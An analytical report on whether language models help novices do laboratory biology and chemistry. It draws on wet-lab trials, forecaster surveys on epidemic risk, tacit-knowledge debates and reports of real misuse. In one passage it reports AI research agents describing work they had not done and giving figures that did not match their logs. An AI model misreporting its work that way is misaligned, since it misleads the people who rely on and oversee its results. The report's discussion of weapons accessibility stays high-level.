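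The contrast between cell culture and cloning may also apply to chemistry. Cell culture is a routine that thousands of people have described in much the same way, and participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it. Cloning required an answer that was exactly right for one design. In chemistry, filtering and drying a product are routine, but the right conditions for an unfamiliar reaction depend on that reaction, and Wang and colleagues found models poor at predicting whether reactions would work. A generalist might therefore get good help with the routine operations and much less with the reaction itself. This is a guess from only two tasks, though, and the models' poor result in cloning could be chance.

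The results that depend on living material may not carry over to chemistry. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trembling hand can break some strands of DNA, and that the slight heat from moving a liquid can damage some proteins. Most compounds in everyday chemistry are tougher, and they don't need regular feeding as living cells do. In that respect, chemistry may be easier for a beginner.

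Chemistry may be harder in other respects. Air or moisture can ruin some reactions, and a mistake can cause a fire or release a toxic gas. A failed attempt used up only time and supplies for Active Site's participants, so they could fail repeatedly, and many did. A beginner in chemistry can't safely learn by trial and error as much. Wrong advice from a model would also matter more if the user could get hurt by following it.

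Beginners in chemistry may also find it harder to learn what went wrong. When Active Site's participants submitted DNA, an outside company sequenced it and returned the result within 24 hours. Someone who makes a brown powder instead of a blue one needs an instrument to identify it, and then has to interpret the spectrum.

Manual skill was a smaller obstacle in two tasks of the Active Site trial than many people assumed. Without a mentor or a model, 78% of the control group eventually met a strict standard for pipetting, typically in eight attempts, and more than half learned to keep cells alive. Biologists often argue that manual skill will hold novices back whatever a model tells them. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn from a mentor, and notes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette correctly. The trial supports this argument only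 in part, so it would be unwise to count on manual skill as the main obstacle in chemistry without testing it.

The estimated benefit of 1.42 doesn't necessarily apply to chemistry, because it is for a hypothetical task of the same kind as the five in the trial, none of which was a chemistry task. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or make anything in quantity, all of which a real chemistry project can require.

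## Why people get less help than the model could give

METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, people who could consult o3 and several other leading models finished Active Site's core laboratory tasks no more often than people with only the internet. There was a similar gap in desk trials, where novices using models usually scored lower than the best model did alone.

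There are three main explanations. Models may make mistakes on real work that tests don't reveal. Users may fail to get a good answer out of the model or to notice a bad one. Or the work may require manual skill that people can't get from an answer. Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the problem is the models' mistakes, the next release may fix much of it, but if the problem is a lack of manual skill, even a model that is always right would leave most beginners stuck.

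### Where the cloning task went wrong

Active Site's molecular cloning task is useful here because it had a thinking part and a manual part. Participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a method for joining them, which required no manual skill. Then they had to join the pieces at the bench.

In the trial's original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requests were marked correct. Only 12 of those 56 people (21%) went on to make both designs, so inexperience at the bench, rather than trouble choosing materials, looked like the main obstacle.

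Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. Asking for the right pieces along with others doesn't show that someone knew which to use, so the reanalysis counted what each person used in their last attempt. By that count, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method.

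| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both designs | 12 | 41% |

So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original records implied.

By a rough estimate from the table, about 25 people would have finished if all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the bench 41% of the time. If the choices had stayed the same but nobody had failed at the bench, 29 would have finished. Fixing either problem alone would therefore have helped about equally, but more than half of the 77 people would still have had no result.

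The true bench rate is probably below 41%, though. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Counting only the last attempt also raises the figure, because someone who chose correctly, failed at the bench, lost confidence and switched to a wrong combination counts as having chosen badly, while everyone who succeeded counts as having chosen well.

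A wrong choice could be the model's fault or the user's. Joe Torres of Active Site told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". But a vague question can also produce a wrong answer, and the notebook entry looks the same in both cases.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that the mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. If a newer model can give good advice from a poor prompt, part of what looked like the user's failure was a weakness in the model that developers could remove. However, correct advice on an old question isn't enough to finish an experiment, because a beginner with the right pieces and a suitable method would still face the stage at which 17 of 29 people failed.

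The reanalysis is also better at explaining why few people succeeded than why the models gave no uplift. The control group had to make the same choices, and it did slightly better at cloning. Bad advice explains the lack of uplift only if it left people no better off than an ordinary web search would have. The table covers only people with models, but the same count from the control group's notebooks would test this.

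### Asking well and spotting mistakes

Active Site's participants sent 23 prompts a day on average, but Hong and colleagues report that total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Four in ten never uploaded an image for analysis, although beginners often need to know whether something looks right.

The data don't show whether people would have done better if they had used the models more. The odds ratio for success at cell culture was 1.39 for heavier use (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

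A small amount of expertise in the prompt can make a large difference, according to *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). (This test is different from LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions.) Its 20 tasks were built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent was given everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to decide what experiment to run next. Its answer was then marked against the laboratory's decision on 20 to 22 criteria.

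The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. By giving one-sentence hints, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. A generalist doesn't know which detail to mention, so can't supply the hint that a specialist could give without thinking. The scores may be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one. There were also only 20 tasks, all in biology, which is too few to conclude much about chemistry.

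After getting an answer from a model, the user still has to check it. Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine recent systems 15 open research problems, some of them in computational chemistry, with powerful computers and no time limit. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions that the scientists behind the problems had set. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the model described work that it hadn't done. Some papers contained figures that didn't match the model's logs.

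A specialist might suspect such a paper and ask for the logs, but a generalist would probably see nothing unusual in it. However, the problems were far harder than anything a beginner is likely to ask, and GPT-6 Astra was the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. There is also good reason to ignore the ranking, because GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers and had the most without violations.

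### The gap in work that needs no laboratory

Manual skill is not the whole explanation, because a large medical trial found that people also get less than the full benefit of a model in work that they do entirely by reading, talking or typing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

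| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People given models did no better than the control group on either question. On the first, the models alone were right 19 times out of 20, so a more accurate model could have added very little. Most of the 60-point loss came from the interaction between the model and the person.

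The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see how this happened. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information back. In these conversations, the models had only what participants thought worth mentioning, rather than the whole scenario they were given when tested alone. Similarly, the beginner with a flask of brown pigment may not mention that the flask stood open overnight.

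This trial is stronger evidence about the general public than about capable generalists. The participants were acting out a scenario, so they had less reason to persist than someone with real chest pain. They also couldn't test the answer, whereas a chemist who gets bad advice can run the reaction and see that it fails.

People can test a model's advice on hacking without a lab, but they still struggled to complete attacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial in which participants at several skill levels attempted simulated attacks from beginning to end, half of them with models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' effect on completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Nearly everybody failed at the harder attacks with or without a model, so the trial could not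 have detected a modest benefit there. The results do suggest that long projects are hard to finish even when they require no lab work.

#### Consultants who had to write code

The most encouraging result for generalists comes from *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, a 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group. More than 480 of the firm's consultants attempted data-science tasks outside their usual skills, some with GPT-4 and some without. On the coding task, consultants with GPT-4 averaged 86% of the score set by the firm's own data scientists, 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it.

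These consultants resemble the capable generalist more than most trial participants do, because they were educated, used to analysing problems, and new to the task. GPT-4 is also older than any model in the Active Site trial, so a better model can't explain the large gain.

The nature of the work is a more likely reason. A consultant can give the model the task in writing, run the code it returns, and paste in any error message. Little gets lost in the description, and many mistakes show up within seconds. More gets lost when someone describes a patient's symptoms or a failed reaction, and mistakes in the model's advice take longer to show up.

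Some chemistry tasks resemble the coding task. One is calculating the quantities for a larger batch of pigment, which the model can do entirely from numbers the user can copy out. Finding out why the batch turned brown is closer to the medical scenarios. A generalist can therefore expect very uneven help within the same project.

The consultants who had used GPT-4 for data science tasks did no better on a later test of what they had learned than those who hadn't. That is fine if the model is always available and can do the next task too. It matters more in a laboratory, where people need to remember what a good result looked like last time.

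#### Teaching chemistry students to ask

Very little of this research is about chemistry. *Can you help ChatGPT get an 'A' in organic chemistry?* (2025) describes a classroom activity for students in the United States and Austria, who learned to use models to predict the products of simple reactions from introductory courses. They practised writing molecules in a form the models could read and putting solved examples into the prompt.

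In surveys before and after the activity, students said they had enjoyed it and felt they had achieved its aims. These answers are useful to a teacher but don't measure uplift, because people can feel that they have learned to use a tool without getting more correct answers from it.

The lesson plan suggests why a generalist might get less out of a model than a chemist. Much of what the students practised was chemistry as well as prompting. Someone who can't draw the starting molecule can't describe it to the model, and choosing good solved examples requires knowing which reactions are similar. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving the lesson to a random half of a class and then counting how many reactions each half predicts correctly with the same model.

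### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Biologists have argued for years about whether a lack of hands-on skill and experienced judgement would stop an untrained person. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this barrier is unreliable. They and four colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, object to the use of “tacit knowledge” for everything from pipetting to a senior scientist's instincts.

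Tacit knowledge is sometimes divided into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that somebody could write down, even if nobody has put it where a beginner would find it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. A language model has the best chance of supplying the weak kind, since somebody may have explained it in a forum post or the appendix of a thesis.

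More important for their argument is how long each skill takes to learn. The chemical counterparts in the last column are only illustrations.

| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it | A counterpart in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Weighing and filtering |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Taking a pigment through all its stages |
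| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Noticing that a product is still wet |
| Adjusting a procedure to the equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years | Making a kilogram with a method written for a gram |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years | Finding out why a reliable reaction has stopped working |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom are real barriers for novices, but they believe the simplest route to biological harm needs only the skills at the top.

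Some of the evidence cited for quick learning is weak. It includes the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living things. Most of these people had teachers, so the figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but not that they can do so alone.

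The Active Site trial is better evidence, because more than half of its control group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher. Even the low completion rate is less damaging to SecureBio's case than it seems, because the trial's 156 hours are just under four full working weeks, and the estimates in the table suggest that many beginners would need longer than that to run a whole procedure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the short timeframe, the difficulty of the tasks and the participants' inexperience as likely reasons for the low success rates.

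#### The case that experience does hold people back

Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, disagrees about which skills are needed. He told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to know what went wrong and how to change the next attempt, a skill the article says people can't get from a textbook alone. According to SecureBio's table, that skill takes weeks to years to learn, depending on whether the failure is common.

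The history of weapons programmes partly supports him. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives from several state and terrorist programmes. She found that the work was slow and expensive and rarely gave the results its sponsors expected. As well as money and documents, programmes needed people who could pass on what they knew, and secrecy kept those people apart.

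All of these programmes predate language models, which matters most for communal knowledge. A beginner working alone can now ask a model questions that once required a colleague. But the model has no direct information about the beginner's laboratory, and it can only provide what people wrote down or what it can work out. The programmes also attempted something more ambitious than the simplest route Jia and colleagues have in mind, so their failures don't prove that this route would fail.

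Both sides accept that beginners can learn to pipette and that expert judgement takes years to develop, but they disagree about whether a dangerous project needs that judgement. Nobody can safely settle this with an open experiment, so outsiders have to rely on the opinions of people who know the details. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls information from a model "one small step" on a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She says the risk of the whole path is really hard to test.

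#### Does the argument apply to chemistry?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes part of the difficulty to living organisms, which are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. Chemicals are less sensitive and more predictable, so her findings probably overstate the barrier in chemistry.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but its nerve agent killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995. In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons seemed more accessible than biological ones to a group like Aum.

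But Aum had university-trained chemists, a great deal of money and its own buildings, so it is not a case of generalists succeeding. Even with these resources, the plant it built for large-scale production never reached its planned output. This is consistent with SecureBio's table, which lists adjusting a procedure to a new scale among the skills that take months or years to learn. Quantity matters more in chemistry than in biology, so the argument that basic skills are enough is weaker for chemistry in this respect, even if the small-scale work is easier.

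### What better models would change

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the claims no longer held or had become much weaker. The medical trial used models from 2024 and the Boston Consulting Group study used GPT-4, so both need repeating with current models.

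Some findings will probably become outdated sooner than others. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong piece of DNA, but the next one may get it right. People will keep leaving out important details when they describe a problem, however, unless models get better at asking for them or people learn what to say.

#### Fewer mistakes, and fewer people needed to catch them

More accurate models make fewer mistakes, and it also matters less whether the user catches them. This second effect is less simple than it sounds. To see why, we can return to the invented project that needs 20 correct answers and compare a generalist who accepts every answer with a specialist who notices and corrects half of the wrong ones.

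| Accuracy of each answer | Generalist finishes | Specialist finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

The specialist and the generalist both gain from every improvement in the model's accuracy. But when accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the specialist's lead grows from 11 percentage points to 24, and it falls below 10 only when accuracy reaches 99%. Models could therefore help specialists much more than generalists for a time, and expertise could still matter much less later. These figures are for users who stay equally watchful as accuracy rises. People may well check less carefully as mistakes become rare, which would reduce the specialist's lead.

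#### Seeing what the user sees

Better models should also partly make up for users' poor descriptions. The 2026 models already handle bad prompts better than earlier ones did, and a model that asks good follow-up questions can recover some of what the user left out.

Interpreting experimental results is harder than most tests make it look. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Older tests may miss this because they use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. OpenAI's new benchmark instead uses raw data from 100 routine biology tasks. But it still starts from data that somebody has collected, whereas a beginner may not have recorded something as basic as the temperature, and even a very good model would then have to work without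 it.

#### Machines in place of hands

Better text will not improve a person's manual skill. Video might help more, since Active Site's participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Practice will help more than video, and a model can make practice more efficient by explaining what to change.

Another way around the problem is to let machines do the work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran them. Over six months, the cost of making a fluorescent protein fell to $422 a gram, compared with a previous best of $698.

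The people involved were not beginners. They chose the problem, set the limits within which GPT-5 could work, and improved some of the materials partway through. Those improvements account for an unknown part of the saving. The project shows that a model can work without a person at the bench, but not that a generalist could have run it.

Access to such laboratories is getting easier, though. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists describe a procedure in plain language and get a quote for having robots run it, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. This could remove much of the need for manual skill for an engineer with a harmless project and a budget. It also gives the company a chance to ask what an experiment is for before running it.

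So far, industry leaders report little benefit from AI in lab work. In a spring 2026 survey that R&D World cites, 54% of 300 industry leaders saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it in the wet lab. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents probably chose only one area each. Some who chose regulatory work may also have seen smaller benefits in the lab, which the 1% would not include.

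Chemistry may also be slower to automate than the protein project suggests. That project repeated one kind of small liquid experiment thousands of times, which suits robots. Making a pigment can involve handling powders, heating, filtering and drying, and a larger batch needs different equipment. A generalist who orders the small-scale work from a robotic laboratory would still have to find someone who knows how to make a kilogram of the pigment.

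## What experts and forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two surveys about language models and biological risk. Developers had mostly used words such as "approaching" to describe the help they expected models to give. The institute instead asked for probabilities, so the accuracy of the answers can be measured against later results.

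### The risk of an epidemic in 2028

The first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by WISH Pittsburgh. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

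The main question was how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The institute then described thirteen abilities that models might show in early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Several other abilities had a similar effect, and the forecasters answered much as the experts did.

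Most respondents thought AI would match the best of five teams only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio checked and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, writing good long answers to questions about biological threats.

The experts expected protections to reduce the risk substantially. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models were also closed (so nobody could download them), developers guarded against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the protections remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But DNA screening is specific to biology, and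 the survey doesn't estimate how much controls on chemical materials would reduce risk.

The experts gave a higher risk if a model does well on a written test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts can make influenza virus (1.25%), although the second is much closer to an actual epidemic. The difference could be noise in a panel of 46, or people may not be able to reliably tell 1.25% from 1.5% for an event they have never seen.

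### Guessing the Active Site result

The second survey asked for predictions about a laboratory trial that was about to end. Active Site, which was running the trial, contacted the institute in August 2025, and the institute recruited 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without models.

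*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median respondent expected 12% with only the internet and 27% with models. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the group medians, so they only approximate the uplift a typical respondent expected.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Risk ratio |
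|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 |

Of the three groups, the biosecurity experts came second and the virologists last. The virologists' result is surprising because they know the work so well, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

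The virologists predicted that 40% of beginners would succeed with models, but only 5.2% did. About two-thirds of that gap came from overrating the beginners themselves, since the virologists expected nearly a third to succeed with only the internet. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how many ways there are to get it wrong. For the whole panel, about a quarter of the error came from overrating beginners and the rest from overrating what models would add.

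Chance could explain the first of these errors but not the second. If 12% of such people could finish with only the internet, a group of 76 would still have five or fewer finishers about 9% of the time. If 27% could finish with models, a group of 77 would almost never have as few as four. If 16% could, as the superforecasters predicted, a result that low would occur in only about one in 300 trials.

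The panel's expected risk ratio is harder to rule out. All three ratios in the table are inside the trial's wide confidence interval, while all three absolute differences are above the trial's upper limit of 6.9 points. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the forecast that models would add 15 points, but only weak evidence against the forecast that they would double a low success rate.

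#### Changing their minds, slightly

Respondents had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change, given that respondents had just learned that models helped much less than they thought. But the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. An attack also requires somebody who wants to carry one out. Respondents rightly cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a complete virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

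The nine who raised their estimates may have been reacting to other people's answers, which they also saw in the second round. Opinions also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but agreement reached after seeing everyone else's numbers is weaker evidence than agreement reached independently.

### Too slow on models, too hopeful about novices

Respondents in the first survey expected models to reach expert level on a written test at least five years later than they did. Respondents in the second expected novices to get a large benefit from models already at that level, but the trial found none on its main measure. The surveys had different panels, so the second group wasn't overcorrecting for an earlier mistake of its own.

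Both errors may have come from respondents treating the test as a stand-in for practical skill. Someone who believes that a model must be a very capable laboratory adviser to match top virologists on the test would expect that to take a long time. Once a model had matched them, the same person would expect beginners using it to do well. The surveys didn't ask about this reasoning, so this is a guess, but many people thought this way at the time. In the July 2025 TIME article, Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the first study, said that the expertise needed to cause a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people". That month, most of Active Site's participants were failing at their laboratory work.

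Based on these two records, experts probably expect models to pass the next written benchmark later than they will, and probably overestimate how much a beginner will gain from the model that passes it. These errors bias a forecast about generalists in opposite directions, but there is no sound way to offset them because the first is measured in years and the second in percentage points.

The record is also short, with only one result on each side. Forecasters could underestimate the result of the next laboratory trial, especially if they have given too much weight to the last one.

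### Turning skill into risk

The second panel also considered hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial in 2026. Its median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models finished, against 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants finished. The first panel had given a similar estimate, 1.5%, for a good score on a written test. The two panels defined an outbreak slightly differently, but it is hard to see why a good test score should lead to about the same estimate as half of the novices succeeding in the lab.

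By the time of the second survey, models had met the first survey's condition for months. The first panel's forecast implied that estimates would then be near 1.5%, a fivefold increase, but the new panel's starting estimate was again 0.3%. This may be because different people were answering, or because developers had since strengthened their safeguards, which the first panel thought would remove most of the added risk. The first panel may also have overestimated the increase.

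Answers to conditional questions also reflect more than the effect of the ability in question. If someone who expects a model to match virologists in 2032 is asked to suppose that it happens by early 2026, they are also supposing that AI has advanced much faster than they expected. Their estimate of the danger will therefore include whatever else such fast progress might bring.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit model to estimate how gains in skill would change risk, based on historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. If AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave significant help in a study of attack planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper equates this rise to about 10,000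 expected deaths a year (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths), which implies roughly two million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad a very rare event would be. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the analysis gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

That model at least starts from a quantity that a trial can measure. Active Site's participants were also mostly undergraduates, and its result makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 models would produce a 10-point gain within eight weeks, even on tasks easier than making influenza. Nobody has measured the effect over a year.

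#### Why the estimates are so hard to check

Respondents also disagreed widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial best had a median of 0.18%, somewhat below that of the other respondents, but they disagreed with each other almost as much.

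It will take many years to tell which estimate is right. If the true yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of a year without such an outbreak is 99.7%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is 98.5%. Getting through 2028 without an outbreak would therefore be almost no help in choosing between them. Ten years without one would be 97% likely under the lower estimate and 86% likely under the higher one, which is still weak evidence, and models will have changed many times by then.

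Forecasts of trial results don't have this problem, because the results arrive within months. The trial's co-author argues in METR's post that recording predictions beforehand gives readers a useful reference point. In this case, it also revealed a second disagreement, largely unrelated to AI, about how much beginners can do by themselves. Without the recorded predictions of 12% and 27%, both sides could have said afterwards that they had expected the result.

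### Forecasts for the next trials

The second panel also predicted how novices with models would do if Active Site repeated its trial with the same design and newer models. After learning the first result, the median respondent expected 7% of these novices to finish all three core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed near 6.6%, the 2026 forecast would mean almost no benefit from the models.

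The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, that is a difference of about one person, while chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to ten finishers. Respondents seem to have started from the 5.2% they had just seen and added a little.

Seven per cent looks low given what came later. Rodriguez and colleagues think future studies could find greater uplift because newer models give better advice. But the mistakes they traced were in cloning, and participants also have to keep cells alive and produce the virus.

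Repeating the trial at the same size would not show whether the panel is right about slow progress, because reliably distinguishing a success rate of 7% from one of 11% would take about 800 people in each group. A trial with 77 could still detect a large departure from the forecast. If 20 of them finished, for example, the forecast would be clearly wrong, and an unchanged success rate in the control group would show that the models were responsible.

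### Nobody has asked about chemistry

Neither survey included a question about chemistry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on model releases among the topics for a later panel, but not chemistry. Its question about the worst catastrophes concerns events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population, which a chemical attack could not realistically do.

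A chemical forecast would need its own survey, with a much lower casualty threshold, because few past chemical plots caused even 100 casualties. Scaling down the biology estimates would not be enough. Smaller incidents are also more common, so forecasts about them could be checked against real events sooner.

A better first question would be about skill. If Active Site extends its method to chemical synthesis, chemists could predict before the experiment how many engineers would succeed at a harmless synthesis with a model and how many would succeed without one. If chemists are like the virologists, they will overestimate how many succeed without a model.

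## Reports from real use

Chatbot companies, which can see what users type, and police, who can search a suspect's phone, have begun to report on people who asked a model for dangerous specialist help. Unlike the volunteers in a trial, these people had real aims, but the reports rarely show what those people could have done without the model.

### Hundreds of questions about poisons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Pearl dates the conversations to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon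 recipes* says they had been going on since then.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Employees thought that high school biology students could follow some of the instructions. But that is a prediction about users, and the specialists who predicted Active Site's results were far too optimistic about beginners. An expert reading instructions can fill in a missing step without noticing.

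OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company says it contacts law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. It is unclear from a ban whether the person had a victim in mind, was just curious or was writing a crime novel, so these conversations can't show whether the answers changed what anyone could do.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so "hundreds" of people is around one user in a million. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI can count only the people it detects.

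For chemistry, the large share of questions about poisons matters most. Poisoning one person takes far less material than attacking a crowd, so the difficulty of scaling up, which limits chemical weapons, hardly applies. Poisoning one person may also take less specialist skill, in which case a model could add less.

### Two bombings and an arrest

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public online and warned against illegal activity.

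In May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. According to a federal criminal complaint, the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up explosives. In the complaint, prosecutors accused a second man of supplying material for the bomb.

Both devices exploded, but that doesn't prove the chatbots' answers were correct, because both men could also have used other sources. The soldier had years of military training, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a supplier. The cases do show that attackers now ask chatbots some of the questions that earlier attackers typed into search engines.

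Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a lethal toxin from a plant. A lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment.

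A physician with no training in extracting toxins is a good example of a capable generalist. But the police arrested him before any attack, and the accusation that he tried to extract a toxin doesn't show how much the advice helped him.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's investigators had much more evidence, because they could read whole conversations. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in biology. The users were all working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm.

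| User | What the user wanted | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Filters blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit the research |
| Influenza researcher | Help over several weeks with planning experiments and analysing data | Help that Anthropic calls "primarily clerical", from two of its weaker models |
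| Customer of another reseller | A grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Researcher seeking new medicines in venom | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to modify them | Help building both |
| Researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of several toxins | Help with the redesign and with progress reports |

Of the five cases, Anthropic estimates the uplift only for the influenza one, and considers that uplift limited. The grant application, which took an hour, is more impressive because Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. It would save a virologist a lot of time, but an engineer with the same document would still have no high-containment laboratory and little idea whether the hypothesis was any good.

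These cases include no beginners, but that may be because of how Anthropic looked for cases. Its filters aim to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so a blocked beginner would have no long project for Anthropic to describe. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, a search that will mostly find professionals. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

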